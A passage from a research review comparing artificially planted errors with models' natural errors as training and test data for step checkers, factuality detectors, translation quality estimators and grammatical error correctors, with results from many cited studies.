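Wu, Kapur and colleagues also tried prompting language models to plant more natural errors, but the models often announced their mistakes or made implausible ones. Better examples in the prompt might help, but choosing them and controlling how often each error appears would be much like building a rule-based injector. The researchers still think that language models may be the only practical way to plant errors in more complicated reasoning. A model's own errors would be more natural training data, but using them requires a reliable way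 to find them. Step checkers, which are models that judge each step of a solution, are meant to do this, but they often learn from planted errors themselves.

The easiest way to corrupt a solution is to change only some of its numbers. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) did this with GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They raised or lowered numbers by one, or doubled or halved them, until half the steps were wrong.

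In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The correct solution goes from 16 eggs to 13 to 9, and ends with $18. The corrupted one goes from 17 eggs to 12 to 10, then has Janet sell 9 eggs at $1 each and still earn $18. A model attempting the problem would be very unlikely to write this.

*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, by Chi and Wang, plants errors more carefully and recalculates everything after them. The method starts from a chain of logical deductions and picks an error suited to the rule used at that step, such as applying the rule backwards. For most error types, a program then confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Finally, the method translates the correct and faulty chains into ordinary language with the same names and background, so that they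 differ mainly in their reasoning.

These errors can be hard to find. On 100 of the resulting solutions, each seven to ten steps long, GPT-5 identified the first wrong step 57.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 82.5% of the time. Both scored higher when judging individual steps, at 86.6% and 94.1%.

### How people label natural errors

Finding natural errors requires someone to read what a model wrote. In PRM800K, a large collection of labelled solutions, people judged each solution step by step, stopping at the first error. ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) tests step checkers, which must find the earliest error in a solution or conclude that there is none, on problems ranging from school mathematics to olympiads.

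*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains the scoring. If $a_e$ is the checker's accuracy on solutions with an error and $a_c$ its accuracy on correct ones, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_e a_c}{a_e + a_c} .$$

A checker that accepts every solution has $a_c = 1$ but $a_e = 0$, so it scores zero. One that is right on 50% of the faulty solutions and 90% of the correct ones scores 64%.

Ai and colleagues went further by having six experts judge every step in 2,400 solutions, 50,118 steps in all, and record the type and cause of each error. Ten different models wrote most of the solutions. About 21.6% of the steps were wrong, so calling every step correct would give an accuracy of about 78%. GPT-4o judged the steps with 85.1% accuracy, but the two best open models before fine-tuning scored 77.9% and 78.9%, about the same as calling every step correct.

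Labelling steps automatically is cheaper than having people do it. One method has a model continue from each step several times and treats the step as correct if the continuations reach the right answer. Kim and colleagues point out that such methods can reward a wrong step that happens to be useful.

Labels that stop at the first error also leave out the later steps, where models now often notice and repair their own mistakes. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore built a checker that estimates the probability that each step breaks a valid line of reasoning and the probability that it repairs a broken one. Removing the repair estimate lowered the checker's ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 64.5. When an injector carries its error through to the end of a solution, as Chi and Wang's does, the solution gives a checker no examples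 of such repairs.

### Trained on corrupted steps, tested on natural ones

Chi and Wang tested their training data by scoring Llama-3.1-8B on ProcessBench before and after training. Its average score was 4.1 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 examples, and 19.2 after training on 20,000. The examples came from logic rather than mathematics, so the model must have learned something fairly general from the planted errors.

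But a starting score of 4.1 leaves room for easy gains. A model that almost always accepts solutions, or almost always rejects them, can score that low even if it has some ability to judge steps. Part of the improvement may come from learning how to do the task at all. Chi and Wang call the transfer preliminary, and they didn't train another checker on natural errors for comparison.

Gan and colleagues got much higher scores from natural solutions. Their checker, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, scored 58.3 after training on a fifth of PRM800K's human labels, and 65.8 after they added solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. The difference from 19.2 can't be attributed to planting, because the base models and the subject matter also differed. But the result does show that most of the training data doesn't need human labels. In mathematics, at least, researchers can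 also avoid planting errors without using any step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a checker trained this way that scored 8 to 14 points higher on ProcessBench than a model prompted to act as a judge.

Ai and colleagues mixed both kinds of error in their training data. About 15% of the 173,000 examples came from one set of problems, where GPT-4o planted errors in correct solutions. The rest came from solutions that models had written normally, with GPT-4o labelling the steps. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors may be less realistic but value their accurate labels. Fine-tuning raised InternVL2.5-8B's step accuracy on the expert-labelled solutions from 25.6% to 84.5%, almost level with GPT-4o. They didn't train on the two parts separately, so it's unclear how much the planted errors contributed, if anything.

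### A critic for formal mathematics

A more informative comparison comes from autoformalization, the translation of mathematical statements from ordinary language into a language a computer can check, such as Lean. A translation can compile without errors and still have a different meaning from the original. For example, in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers.

In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to find such mistakes. They reviewed about 2,000 faulty translations, listed 28 types of error, and had Claude Sonnet 4 plant errors of these types in correct translations. After discarding results that didn't compile or whose error type was unclear, they had 52,521 faulty translations.

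The version of the critic based on Qwen3-8B had an F1 score of 0.881 on held-out planted errors. On two outside collections of natural errors, it scored 0.596 (ConsistencyCheck) and 0.502 (EPLA).

Much of this drop arises because about three quarters of the translations in the planted test are faulty, compared with about a third in the natural ones. A critic that rejected everything would score about 0.86 on the planted test and 0.50 on ConsistencyCheck. Recall and false alarm rates don't depend on these proportions in the same way, and they can be calculated from the published figures.

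| Test | Recall, untrained | Recall, trained | False alarms, untrained | False alarms, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 87% | 84% | 66% | 18% |
| ConsistencyCheck | 64% | 65% | 32% | 27% |
| EPLA | 53% | 49% | 25% | 21% |

Training the critic cut its false alarms by 48 percentage points on planted errors but by only four or five points on the natural collections, with little change in recall on either. Most of what the critic learned from its training material therefore did not carry over to natural errors.

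Some of the difference may come from how the model handled correct translations rather than errors. Before training, it wrongly rejected two thirds of the correct translations in the planted test but only a quarter to a third of those in the natural tests, so it had less room to improve on the natural tests. Wang and colleagues also warn that EPLA has labelling problems. Smaller versions of the critic gained more. The F1 score of the 1.7-billion-parameter version rose from 0.503 to 0.586 on ConsistencyCheck and from 0.426 to 0.541 on EPLA.

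### A search for false steps

Kim and colleagues tested one method on both planted and natural errors. It needs no labelled steps, but it does need the correct final answer. The method, called Veracity Search, gives each step of a solution a label, true or false, and looks for the set of labels that best fits the answer. For a question $x$, a solution $z$, a set of labels $v$ and the correct answer $y^*$, it uses a language model to calculate

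$$R(v) = P(v \mid x, z)\; P(y^* \mid x, z, v) .$$

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the labels, and the second is the probability it assigns to the correct answer given those labels. Even 11 steps allow 2,048 possible sets of labels, so the search starts from a reasonable guess and flips one label at a time. It always keeps a flip that raises $R$, and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck.

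Kim and colleagues compared planted and natural errors on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, and CommonsenseQA, which asks everyday questions. They planted errors by negating about half of the steps. For natural errors, they had Qwen3-4B write its own solutions and used GPT-4.1's judgments as the correct labels. The table gives the average share of steps that each method labelled correctly. The planted results are for Qwen3-4B.

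| Test | Prompted model, planted | Prompted model, natural | Search, planted | Search, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 59% | 74% | 91% | 92% |
| CommonsenseQA | 52% | 59% | 94% | 86% |

The search kept a clear lead on natural errors. Its drop on CommonsenseQA may not be real, since another table in the paper gives 86% for what appears to be the same planted test. The planted and natural halves of each test are hard to compare, because a method that called every step true would be right about half the time on the planted solutions and probably more often on the natural ones. Some of GPT-4.1's labels may also be wrong.

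For mathematics, Kim and colleagues tested only planted errors, and the search did worse there. With Qwen3-4B, it labelled 71% of GSM8K steps correctly, compared with 62% for the prompted model. They think the random number changes are part of the reason, because a checker has to redo each faulty calculation before it can judge the next step.

A critic normally doesn't have the correct answer, so Kim and colleagues also trained a model to predict the search's labels without it. They then reversed the steps the model labeled false and asked Qwen3-4B for the answer. This raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on planted ProntoQA errors, but only from 71.2% to 73.0% on Qwen3-4B's own solutions. A smaller gain was to be expected because the natural solutions had fewer mistakes to fix, but anyone who saw only the planted results would have overestimated the benefit.

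### Wrong numbers that judges let pass

Some planted errors in mathematics are hard to catch even though they contradict the text around them. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models, and asked three models whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 93% of the solutions both before and after the change, and Qwen3.6 accepted 98% both times. The third judge, a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, accepted 90% before and 92% after.

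The judges were much more sensitive to errors in the final answer. When only the final answer was wrong, acceptance fell to 18%, 34% and 71%. When the same wrong answer also replaced the correct value throughout the solution, V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more solutions, 25% and 54%, even though these contained more errors. Both judges seem to have checked mainly whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

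However, many of the changed numbers may have been harmless. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used them, and a judge could reasonably treat an isolated wrong digit as a slip. The study includes no labelled natural errors, but it contains a hint that natural flaws can be easier to notice. Qwen3.6 approved only 61.6% of the solutions in which older Qwen2.5 models had reached the right answer, though nobody checked whether it was right not to approve the rest.

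In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) planted errors at different points in correct solutions and had a model continue from there. Late errors led to a wrong final answer more often than early ones, apparently because the model often recovered from early errors. Researchers who keep only the planted errors that lead to a wrong answer, as Tsui did for one dataset, will therefore tend to keep late ones.

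An error's position can also affect detection. A prompted Qwen3-8B labelled 86% of steps correctly when Kim and colleagues planted errors only in the first half of ProntoQA solutions, but 68% when they planted them only in the second half. Planting errors at random steps can therefore make a test easier or harder than natural errors would, depending on where the solving model tends to go wrong.

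## Planted and natural errors in summaries, translations and factual answers

Checking a summary's accuracy is slow because somebody has to read it against its source, whereas a calculation can be checked by redoing it. Researchers who wanted automatic checkers for summaries therefore began planting errors early.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, studied the mistakes of the summarization models of the time and found mostly wrong names, numbers and pronouns. To train their checker, FactCC, they took single sentences from news articles and damaged them with four rules:

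- Replace a name with another from the same article. "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux".
- Replace a number or date in the same way. A "$12.6million lien" became a "$3.45million lien".
- Replace a pronoun. "His estranged wife" became "your estranged wife".
- Add or remove "not". "Snow was predicted" became "Snow wasn't predicted".

They also paraphrased sentences by translating them into another language and back, and they randomly repeated or dropped words in both correct and faulty sentences. These changes serve the same purpose as the sham edits described earlier. The process produced about a million examples, half of them faulty, at almost no cost.

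FactCC had a balanced accuracy of 74% on 503 sentences from real model summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on correct sentences and its accuracy on faulty ones, so a detector that labels every sentence the same way scores 50%. Models trained on two large collections of claims written by people scored about 52%. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which Kryściński and colleagues describe as easy for people to spot but hard to turn into a rule.

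Some natural errors look like planted swaps. One summarizer wrote "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41", although in the article the name and age belong to the man's mother. The model had merged two people while shortening a sentence, and a rule for planting errors could produce the same words only by chance.

### A swapped name and an invented event

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested how well such training carries over, using two kinds of news summary. Summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail collection stay close to the article's wording, while those in XSum, a collection of BBC stories, compress the whole article into one freely worded sentence.

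They also compared two ways of planting errors. One followed FactCC's rules. The other took a paraphrasing model's tenth-best paraphrase of a correct summary, which they expected would often contain a mistake. For each collection, they trained up to three types of detector on each kind of planted error. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy.

| Summaries | Injector | Held-out planted errors | Natural errors |
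|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Rules | 95–96% | 72–77% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Paraphrasing model | 91–98% | 64–72% |
| XSum | Rules | 94–96% | 51–54% |
| XSum | Paraphrasing model | 96–98% | 52–54% |

On XSum, the detectors did little better than guessing. Errors from the paraphrasing model should have been more realistic, but they were no better as training data.

One of the articles shows how the errors differ. Australia's consumer watchdog had taken Apple to court because the new iPad did not work on the country's 4G network. A rule can change "its new iPad" to "its new iPhone", and a detector can catch this by comparing product names. Goyal and Durrett give an example of a different type of error, the claim that Apple held a press conference. This is a plausible guess because the article quotes Apple's lawyers, but they were speaking at a court hearing. Good summaries also use words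 that aren't in the article, so a detector can't rely on finding new words and has to judge whether the article implies the event.

FactCC's rules can swap one name for another but can't add an invented event. In 100 XSum summaries by BART, a strong summarizer at the time, 60% of the errors introduced information that was not in the article. On CNN/Daily Mail, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences, which may be why the swaps were more useful there than on XSum.

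Unrealistic errors may explain only part of the poor results on XSum. The injectors started from XSum's reference summaries and treated them as correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that about 75% of these contain unsupported information. Each "summary" is the story's opening sentence, which often includes facts that the rest omits. A detector trained on these summaries would learn to accept unsupported information, which the test set's annotators marked as wrong.

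Accuracy on held-out planted errors rose steadily during training, while accuracy on natural CNN/Daily Mail errors fluctuated. For their main results on CNN/Daily Mail, Goyal and Durrett used a separate set of natural errors to choose which version of each detector to keep, so the 72–77% is probably higher than it would have been with planted data alone.

They then trained detectors on 2,000 XSum summaries that people had labelled, far fewer than the 40,000 to 50,000 planted examples. The best scored 78.7%. Part of the gain came from labels that marked the exact words that were wrong. A detector that learned only whether each summary was right or wrong scored 65.6%, still at least 11 points more than the same type of detector trained on planted errors.

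Training on natural errors did not always work better, however. The best detector trained on natural XSum errors scored 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, while detectors trained on planted errors from the right collection had scored up to 76.7%. Which model had made the errors mattered much less. Within XSum, detectors trained on summaries from four other sources scored 74% to 85% on a new summarizer, about the same as when the training data included 200 summaries from that summarizer's output.

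### More fluent errors

A language model can plant errors that fit their context better than random swaps do. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) removed one phrase at a time from correct summaries and had a model fill the gap. They skipped its first few suggestions, which were likely to be right, and used those ranked 5th to 15th. In a manual check of 500 examples, more than 90% were wrong. They then trained a second model, FactEdit, to correct the errors.

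When a similar model trained on rule-made errors edited BART's CNN/Daily Mail summaries, the share that FactCC judged accurate fell from 76% to 50%. FactEdit left that share almost unchanged, at 75%, and raised it from 22% to 24% on XSum. It helped some weaker summarizers far more, raising the share for one of them from 22% to 50% on XSum.

The more fluent errors were clearly better training data than the swaps, but they gave little benefit on the strongest summarizer in the study. The scores are also weak evidence about natural errors, because they came from automatic judges trained on planted ones.

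### Summaries written to mislead

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic mainly on natural flaws. In their test, readers looked for flaws in three kinds of summary: one by a model, an honest one by a person, and one the same person wrote to mislead. In the misleading summaries, the writers aimed for severe flaws that would take a long time to find. Some contradicted something the text only implied, while others left out an important detail. The writers also described each flaw, much as CriticGPT's contractors later did.

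Half of the readers saw eight critiques from the model, and they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without help. A critic trained on natural flaws can therefore help people find planted ones. Most studies test transfer in the other direction, from planted flaws to natural ones.

Unaided readers criticized 54% of the model-written summaries, and readers with help criticized 78%. These figures can't be compared with the 27% and 45%, because nobody knew how many flaws the model's summaries contained or whether every criticism was fair. For the misleading summaries, the writers did judge whether the criticisms were fair, and found 71% valid when readers had help and 73% when they did not. The extra criticisms were therefore about as sound as the rest, which is evidence that readers were not simply accepting whatever the critic suggested.

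### Falsehoods written by language models

Many newer detectors that check whether a document supports an answer still learn from artificial errors. *FaithLens* (2025) explains that models trained on natural language inference struggle to detect the variety of unsupported claims, so recent work has turned to generated training data.

The way errors are planted can greatly change how hard they are to detect. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that measure how close an answer is in meaning to its source. When the wrong answers had been swapped in from other questions, the detectors raised no false alarms. On HaluEval, they wrongly flagged every correct answer. This result compares two ways of planting errors, although the paper presents it as a contrast between synthetic and real ones. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, and Belikova and Rykov (2026) accordingly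 class HaluEval as synthetic in *Mycelium*, a review of such tests.

In their work on peer reviews, Lin and colleagues directly tested transfer to natural errors. They built a tree of 265 types and subtypes of false claim, such as a wrong number or a misattributed result. They used a language model to rewrite sentences in real reviews to fit these types, then discarded rewrites that kept the original meaning. They trained a detector on reviews from one conference and tested it on both planted errors and people's own mistakes in reviews from another.

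The table below compares the detector's results before and after this training. The false alarm rates on planted errors are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Errors | Recall, untrained | Recall, trained | False alarms, untrained | False alarms, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 61% | 85% | about 36% | about 13% |
| Natural | 95% | 100% | 30% | 22% |

Training improved recall and the false alarm rate on both planted and natural errors, so some skill transferred. But the untrained model already caught 19 of the 20 natural errors, and training cut the false alarm rate by only 7 points on natural reviews, compared with about 23 on the planted test. The critic of formal mathematics in the previous section showed a similar pattern. With 20 errors, even a model that caught all of them could have a true recall as low as 86%.

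These natural errors may also have been unusually easy to notice, because two annotators found them by comparing 1,161 reviews with the papers. That could explain why the untrained model did better on them than on the planted ones.

The main weakness is false alarms. Of 272 flagged reviews, 20 (about 7%) contained an error. In a separate check, people examined 200 flagged passages from a larger collection and confirmed errors in 11. Some alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the submitted paper. The training data may have included few cases like this, because Lin and colleagues planted errors only in reviews whose points agreed with the conference's summary of all the reviews, so the clean training examples were tidier than ordinary reviews.

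Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training, caught 17 of the 20 errors and raised false alarms on about three reviews (0.3%). For this task, the stronger general model was far more useful than a smaller one trained on planted errors.

### Translation errors and their labels

In machine translation, quality estimation means judging a translation without a correct one to compare it with. A quality estimator marks the faulty words and scores the whole translation by how many minor, major and critical errors it has for its length. Labelling examples requires professional annotators, so researchers often plant errors in correct translations instead.

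Translation systems can fail in ways that someone planting errors by editing correct sentences would rarely imitate. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) cites Guerreiro and colleagues, who argued that synthetic errors are fundamentally different from the worst natural failures, such as output that gets stuck repeating itself or has lost all connection with the source.

Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, tried to narrow the gap between planted and natural errors for more ordinary errors. One earlier method replaced random passages with words to which a translation model assigned lower probability, which made the text less fluent. Another asked GPT-4 to write errors of a given severity, which were fluent but unlike the mistakes good translation systems make.

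Geng and colleagues instead had a translation model translate the source sentence, but forced it to use the next word of the correct translation whenever it gave that word a high enough probability. Otherwise, the model chose the word itself. The result stays close to the correct translation and departs from it mainly where the model gave the correct word too low a probability. These errors are close to natural ones because the model produced them while translating, without being asked to make mistakes.

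The table shows how well the estimators ranked real translations by quality, measured by rank correlation with human judgments, multiplied by 100. Each estimator trained first on artificial errors alone and then also on human-labelled translations.

| Source of errors | English–German, artificial only | English–German, human labels added | Chinese–English, artificial only | Chinese–English, human labels added |
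|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less likely words | 24 | 38 | 7 | 39 |
| GPT-4 on request | 12 | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| Constrained translation | 36 | 43 | 38 | 46 |

Constrained translation worked best in every column. With only artificial errors, it matched or came close to what the other two methods achieved with human labels. The comparison with GPT-4 is uneven because the GPT-4 method had 10,000 examples and the others had 500,000. When both had 10,000 examples, constrained translation still ranked translations better than the GPT-4 method but was slightly worse at marking individual words. Adding human labels improved even the best method by 7 to 9 points, so the artificial data was not a full substitute for them.

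Much of the improvement came from the labels. The simplest method marks every word in an artificial translation that differs from the correct translation, but some of those words are acceptable alternatives. Geng and colleagues therefore had a second translation model reconsider each marked word. They also extended the marks to whole phrases, as human annotators tend to do. In one example, the differing words were "action with his", and the final label covered "take some action with his consent".

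Without the phrase step, the English–German score fell from 36 to 31. With neither step, it fell to 11, although the translations were the same. Researchers may therefore blame poor transfer on unrealistic errors when the real problem is that the labels follow a different convention from the test's.

The model that graded the translations also had to be different from the one that wrote them. When one model did both, it was too confident in its own work, and the score was 26. The score was 30 with a different grader of similar strength and 36 with a stronger one. The writing model had to be neither too strong nor too weak, because the strongest made very few errors to learn from and the weakest made errors less like those in real translations.

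Hebrew–English had no human-labelled training examples. The estimator trained on artificial errors scored 56, and CometKiwi, a model seven times larger that was trained on human labels for other language pairs, scored 55. The scores are nearly tied, but they fit the results on news summaries. Artificial errors in the kind of text being evaluated can be at least as useful for training as natural errors from a different kind of text.

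### Omissions and disagreement

Most of this work covers only false or unsupported statements, but a summary can also mislead by leaving out a crucial fact or giving a minor point too much weight. A rule can easily delete a sentence, but judging whether the deletion matters requires some idea of what the reader needs. The people who wrote misleading summaries for Saunders and colleagues could make that judgment, and omissions were also the most common subject of their critic's comments. FactCC's rules plant no omissions, and Lin and colleagues deliberately excluded problems such as tone and unfair judgments of a paper's novelty.

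People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Kryściński and colleagues asked paid workers whether summary sentences were consistent with their articles, the workers' agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even Goyal and Durrett, who designed their own list of error types, agreed on which passages were wrong only 74% of the time.

Agreement on the exact words is lower still. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 model answers in which several annotators had marked the false passages. They compared each annotator's marks with the majority view of the others. The average F1 score was 0.65 when they counted overlapping characters and 0.29 when the passages had to match exactly. One annotator had often marked a short phrase while another had marked the longer phrase around it.

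Annotators overlook errors too. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that many unsupported passages in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of natural errors, are unlabelled. If a detector correctly flags one of these passages, the result is counted as a false alarm.

Mistaken labels make transfer from planted to natural errors look worse than it is, because they affect natural errors much more than planted ones, whose position is known. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time on both planted and natural answers, and the labels on natural answers are right 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. The detector will agree with those labels in 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5% of cases, so its accuracy will seem to drop by more than 13 points on natural answers.

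Disagreement of this kind could explain part of the drop on CNN/Daily Mail, but not the near-chance results on XSum, because the detector trained on natural errors scored 78.7% against labels from the same annotation effort.

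## Grammatical error correction as a precedent

Grammatical error correction is the task of turning a sentence such as "We went shop on Saturday" into "We went shopping on Saturday". Programs learn it from pairs of sentences, one with errors and one corrected. Correct text is plentiful, but people have to annotate learners' writing by hand, and learners and companies are often reluctant to share it. In 2019 the largest public collection, Lang-8, had about two million pairs, many of them only partly corrected. Researchers therefore began planting errors in correct text long before anyone trained an AI critic. *Artificial Error Generation with Machine Translation and Syntactic Patterns* (Rei, Felice and colleagues, 2017) cites examples from as early as 2006.

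The field also has a standard way to sort errors. The tool ERRANT compares a faulty sentence with its correction, isolates each change and gives it one of 25 tags, such as spelling, word order or subject-verb agreement. The usual score is $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ but gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P + R} .$$

Unless otherwise stated, the scores below are $F_{0.5}$ on real errors, multiplied by 100. $F_{0.5}$ weights precision more heavily than recall, so a corrector with 50% precision and 25% recall scores 41.7, while one with 25% precision and 50% recall scores 27.8.

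### Four ways to spoil a sentence

The table shows the same sentence after each main treatment. Systems built by Rei and colleagues produced the versions for measured frequencies and reversed translation. The other two faulty versions are invented.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| None | We are a well-mixed class with equal numbers of boys and girls |
| Random noise | [blank] are [blank] class under [blank] [blank] numbers [blank] and seven [blank] |
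| Rules with measured frequencies | We are a well-mixed class with equal numbers of boys an girls |
| Reversed translation | We are a well-mixed class with equals numbers of boys and girls |
| Tag for subject-verb agreement | We is a well-mixed class with equal numbers of boys and girls |

Random noise is not modeled on the errors learners make. In *An Empirical Study of Incorporating Pseudo Data into Grammatical Error Correction*, Kiyono, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) replaced half the words with a blank, deleted 15%, inserted a random word in another 15% of cases and left 20% unchanged.

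Rei and colleagues built their rules from corrections in English exam scripts, with up to one word of context on either side. They kept the 35,625 patterns that occurred at least five times and applied them in reverse to error-free sentences. They also used the scripts to set how many errors each sentence received. An earlier system had planted only five types of error, which made up 36% of the errors in a common training set. Adding that system's errors to the real ones raised a detector's score on exam scripts from 44.8 to 46.5, while adding errors of all types instead raised it to 47.8.

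Matching the frequencies of real errors isn't enough if the errors are planted in the wrong kind of text. In *Learning to combine Grammatical Error Corrections*, Kantor, Katz and colleagues (2019) planted errors at the frequencies found in a collection of learners' writing. A corrector trained on errors planted in the collection's corrected sentences scored 19, compared with 23 for one trained on the learners' original sentences and their corrections. When they planted the errors in sentences from old books instead, the corrector scored 15 with 650,000 sentences and 13 with seven million.

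Reversed translation trains a model on the same pairs as a corrector but in the opposite direction, from correct to incorrect, so that it can turn new text into something a learner might write. Without further guidance, such a model tends to make simple errors. Stahlberg and Kumar (2021), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*, therefore told the model which type of error to make, using ERRANT tags. Given "There were a lot of sheep", it wrote "sheeps" for a noun inflection error, "There was" for an agreement error and "a lot sheep of" for a word order error. Researchers can request the tags in any proportions.

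### Could a person tell the difference?

In *Wronging a Right*, Kasewa, Stenetorp and Riedel (2018) tested how realistic the errors made by reversed translation are. They mixed 50 generated sentences with 50 faulty sentences by learners and asked one person to flag the ones they were confident were artificial. They ran this test for each of three ways of choosing the model's words. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

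| How the model chose its words | Sentences flagged | Flagged correctly | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely word each time | 16 | 13 | 39.4 |
| Random sampling | 22 | 14 | 38.9 |
| Beam search, which compares whole sentences | 14 | 7 | 22.2 |

Kasewa and colleagues concluded from the best score, 39.39, that most of the generated sentences passed as human. But the low scores partly reflect the person's caution in flagging sentences as artificial, since flagging all 100 would have scored 66.7. When the model chose the most likely word each time, 13 of the 16 flags were right, so some of those sentences were recognizably artificial. The evidence that generated sentences passed as human is stronger for beam search, where only half the flags were right, no better than chance. Beam search also produced the best training data of the three methods.

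Even so, the overall mix of its errors was unrealistic. Among errors that Kasewa and colleagues sorted by part of speech, 43% involved nouns and 16% involved verbs, compared with 13% and 34% in the learners' writing. The total variation distance between the two mixes is about 0.37, though part of the difference may come from how different annotators sort errors. A person who judges sentences one at a time can't notice that there are too many noun errors overall.

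Despite the lopsided mix of errors, adding them to the real training data raised a detector's score on exam scripts from 48.2 to 54.6.

### Matching the mix of errors

Stahlberg and Kumar ran a comparison that most work on critics lacks. They took about 60,000 corrected sentences and changed only the faulty versions paired with them. Their corrector scored 33.7 before this training and 50.4 after training on the learners' own faulty sentences. When it trained instead on errors planted by a model, it scored 42.4 if the model had no tags and 48.0 if it did. Planted errors therefore produced about half the gain of real errors without tags in the model, and 86% of it with them. The 86% figure is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the best of 15 variants and they took the tag frequencies from the same sentences they used for scoring.

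They then tried to tailor the errors to particular writers. They measured the tag frequencies for three levels of learner and for native speakers, and planted errors in each group's proportions. They tested the resulting correctors on separate sentences from each group.

| Training errors | Test: beginners | Test: intermediate | Test: advanced | Test: native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50.3 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 42.1 |
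| Planted, beginners' mix | 47.4 | 46.2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Planted, intermediate mix | 47.1 | 46.0 | 40.9 | 38.0 |
| Planted, advanced mix | 47.1 | 46.2 | 37.1 | 39.1 |
| Planted, native mix | 47.8 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 42.9 |

In Stahlberg and Kumar's tests on native English, a correction model scored higher when trained on errors planted in the proportions typical of native speakers than when trained on real errors, 42.9 to 42.1. They attribute this to the planted errors matching the test more closely. The real errors came from writers of mixed proficiency, and native speakers make more punctuation and spelling errors but fewer errors with words such as "the".

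However, the native mix was also the best planted mix for every group of learners, beating even the mix made to match that group. It beat the average of the three learner mixes by 4.2 points on native English and by 3.8 points on advanced learners' English. Much of its advantage may therefore come from something that helps any corrector, and only a little from matching native writers' errors. The lead over real data is also less than a point on about 500 sentences, so it could be due to chance.

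Matching mattered even less on a larger scale. Stahlberg and Kumar planted errors in 200 million sentences from the web, trained correctors on them and then fine-tuned the correctors on real errors. The correctors scored 51.4 when the errors were planted without tags, 54.7 when the tags were matched to the test set, and 54.5 when every tag was used equally often. Stahlberg and Kumar conclude that variety is more important than the right proportions in the first stage of training.

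Their method chose tags without regard to the sentence, which might have no natural place for the error. Rahman (2022), in *Judge a Sentence by Its Content to Generate Grammatical Errors*, had a model choose tags to suit each sentence. With 700,000 pairs from each method, the score rose from 26.3 to 30.3 on one test but only from 33.9 to 34.2 on another. The two methods also used different models to write the errors, so the choice of tags may not explain the whole improvement.

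### When crude errors work as well

Random noise can improve a corrector, which suggests that planted errors don't have to be realistic to be useful. When Kiyono and colleagues added about 1.4 million planted pairs to 560,000 real ones, the corrector scored 41.4 with noise and 39.7 with reversed translation, compared with 38.8 without planted errors. Reversed translation did better than noise, 44.5 to 42.0, when they planted errors in 14 million sentences and trained on those before the real errors.

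Noise may have worked because filling in blanks teaches a model what correct English looks like, whatever errors it later has to correct. This would have helped Kiyono and colleagues, who trained their correctors from scratch. A modern critic starts from a language model already trained on vast amounts of text, so it would probably gain less.

Htut and Tetreault (2019), in *The Unbearable Weight of Generating Artificial Errors for Grammatical Error Correction*, also found that implausible errors could help. One of their generators turned "not much better" into "not much downward". But when correctors had only about 52,000 real pairs, adding a million planted ones raised the scores of three out of four models from 8–11 to 16–26.

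This is weaker evidence against realism than it appears. The generators had learned from more than a million real pairs, most of which were not in the correctors' training data, so some of the benefit may have come from real errors passed on through the generator. When the correctors also trained on all the real pairs, adding a million planted ones from the best generator raised two models' scores by 4 and 9 points but lowered the other two by 5 and 12. With no real pairs, the best score was 12.8.

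Errors planted by rule gave far worse results in the same study. Adding 10,000 of them to more than a million real pairs cut one model's score from 43.6 to 2.8. Such a small share of unrealistic errors shouldn't do so much damage, so a fault in how the data were prepared seems at least as likely a cause as the errors' lack of realism.

### After training on real errors

The differences between injectors tend to shrink once a corrector has also learned from real errors. In *A Comparative Study of Synthetic Data Generation Methods for Grammatical Error Correction*, White and Rozovskaya (2020) compared two rule-based methods. One replaced words with a spellchecker's suggestions for them. The other reversed corrections found in 2,000 learner sentences, and also swapped prepositions, verb forms, and singular and plural nouns. They tested both methods on exam scripts and on a second collection,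 mostly texts from the teaching website Write & Improve.

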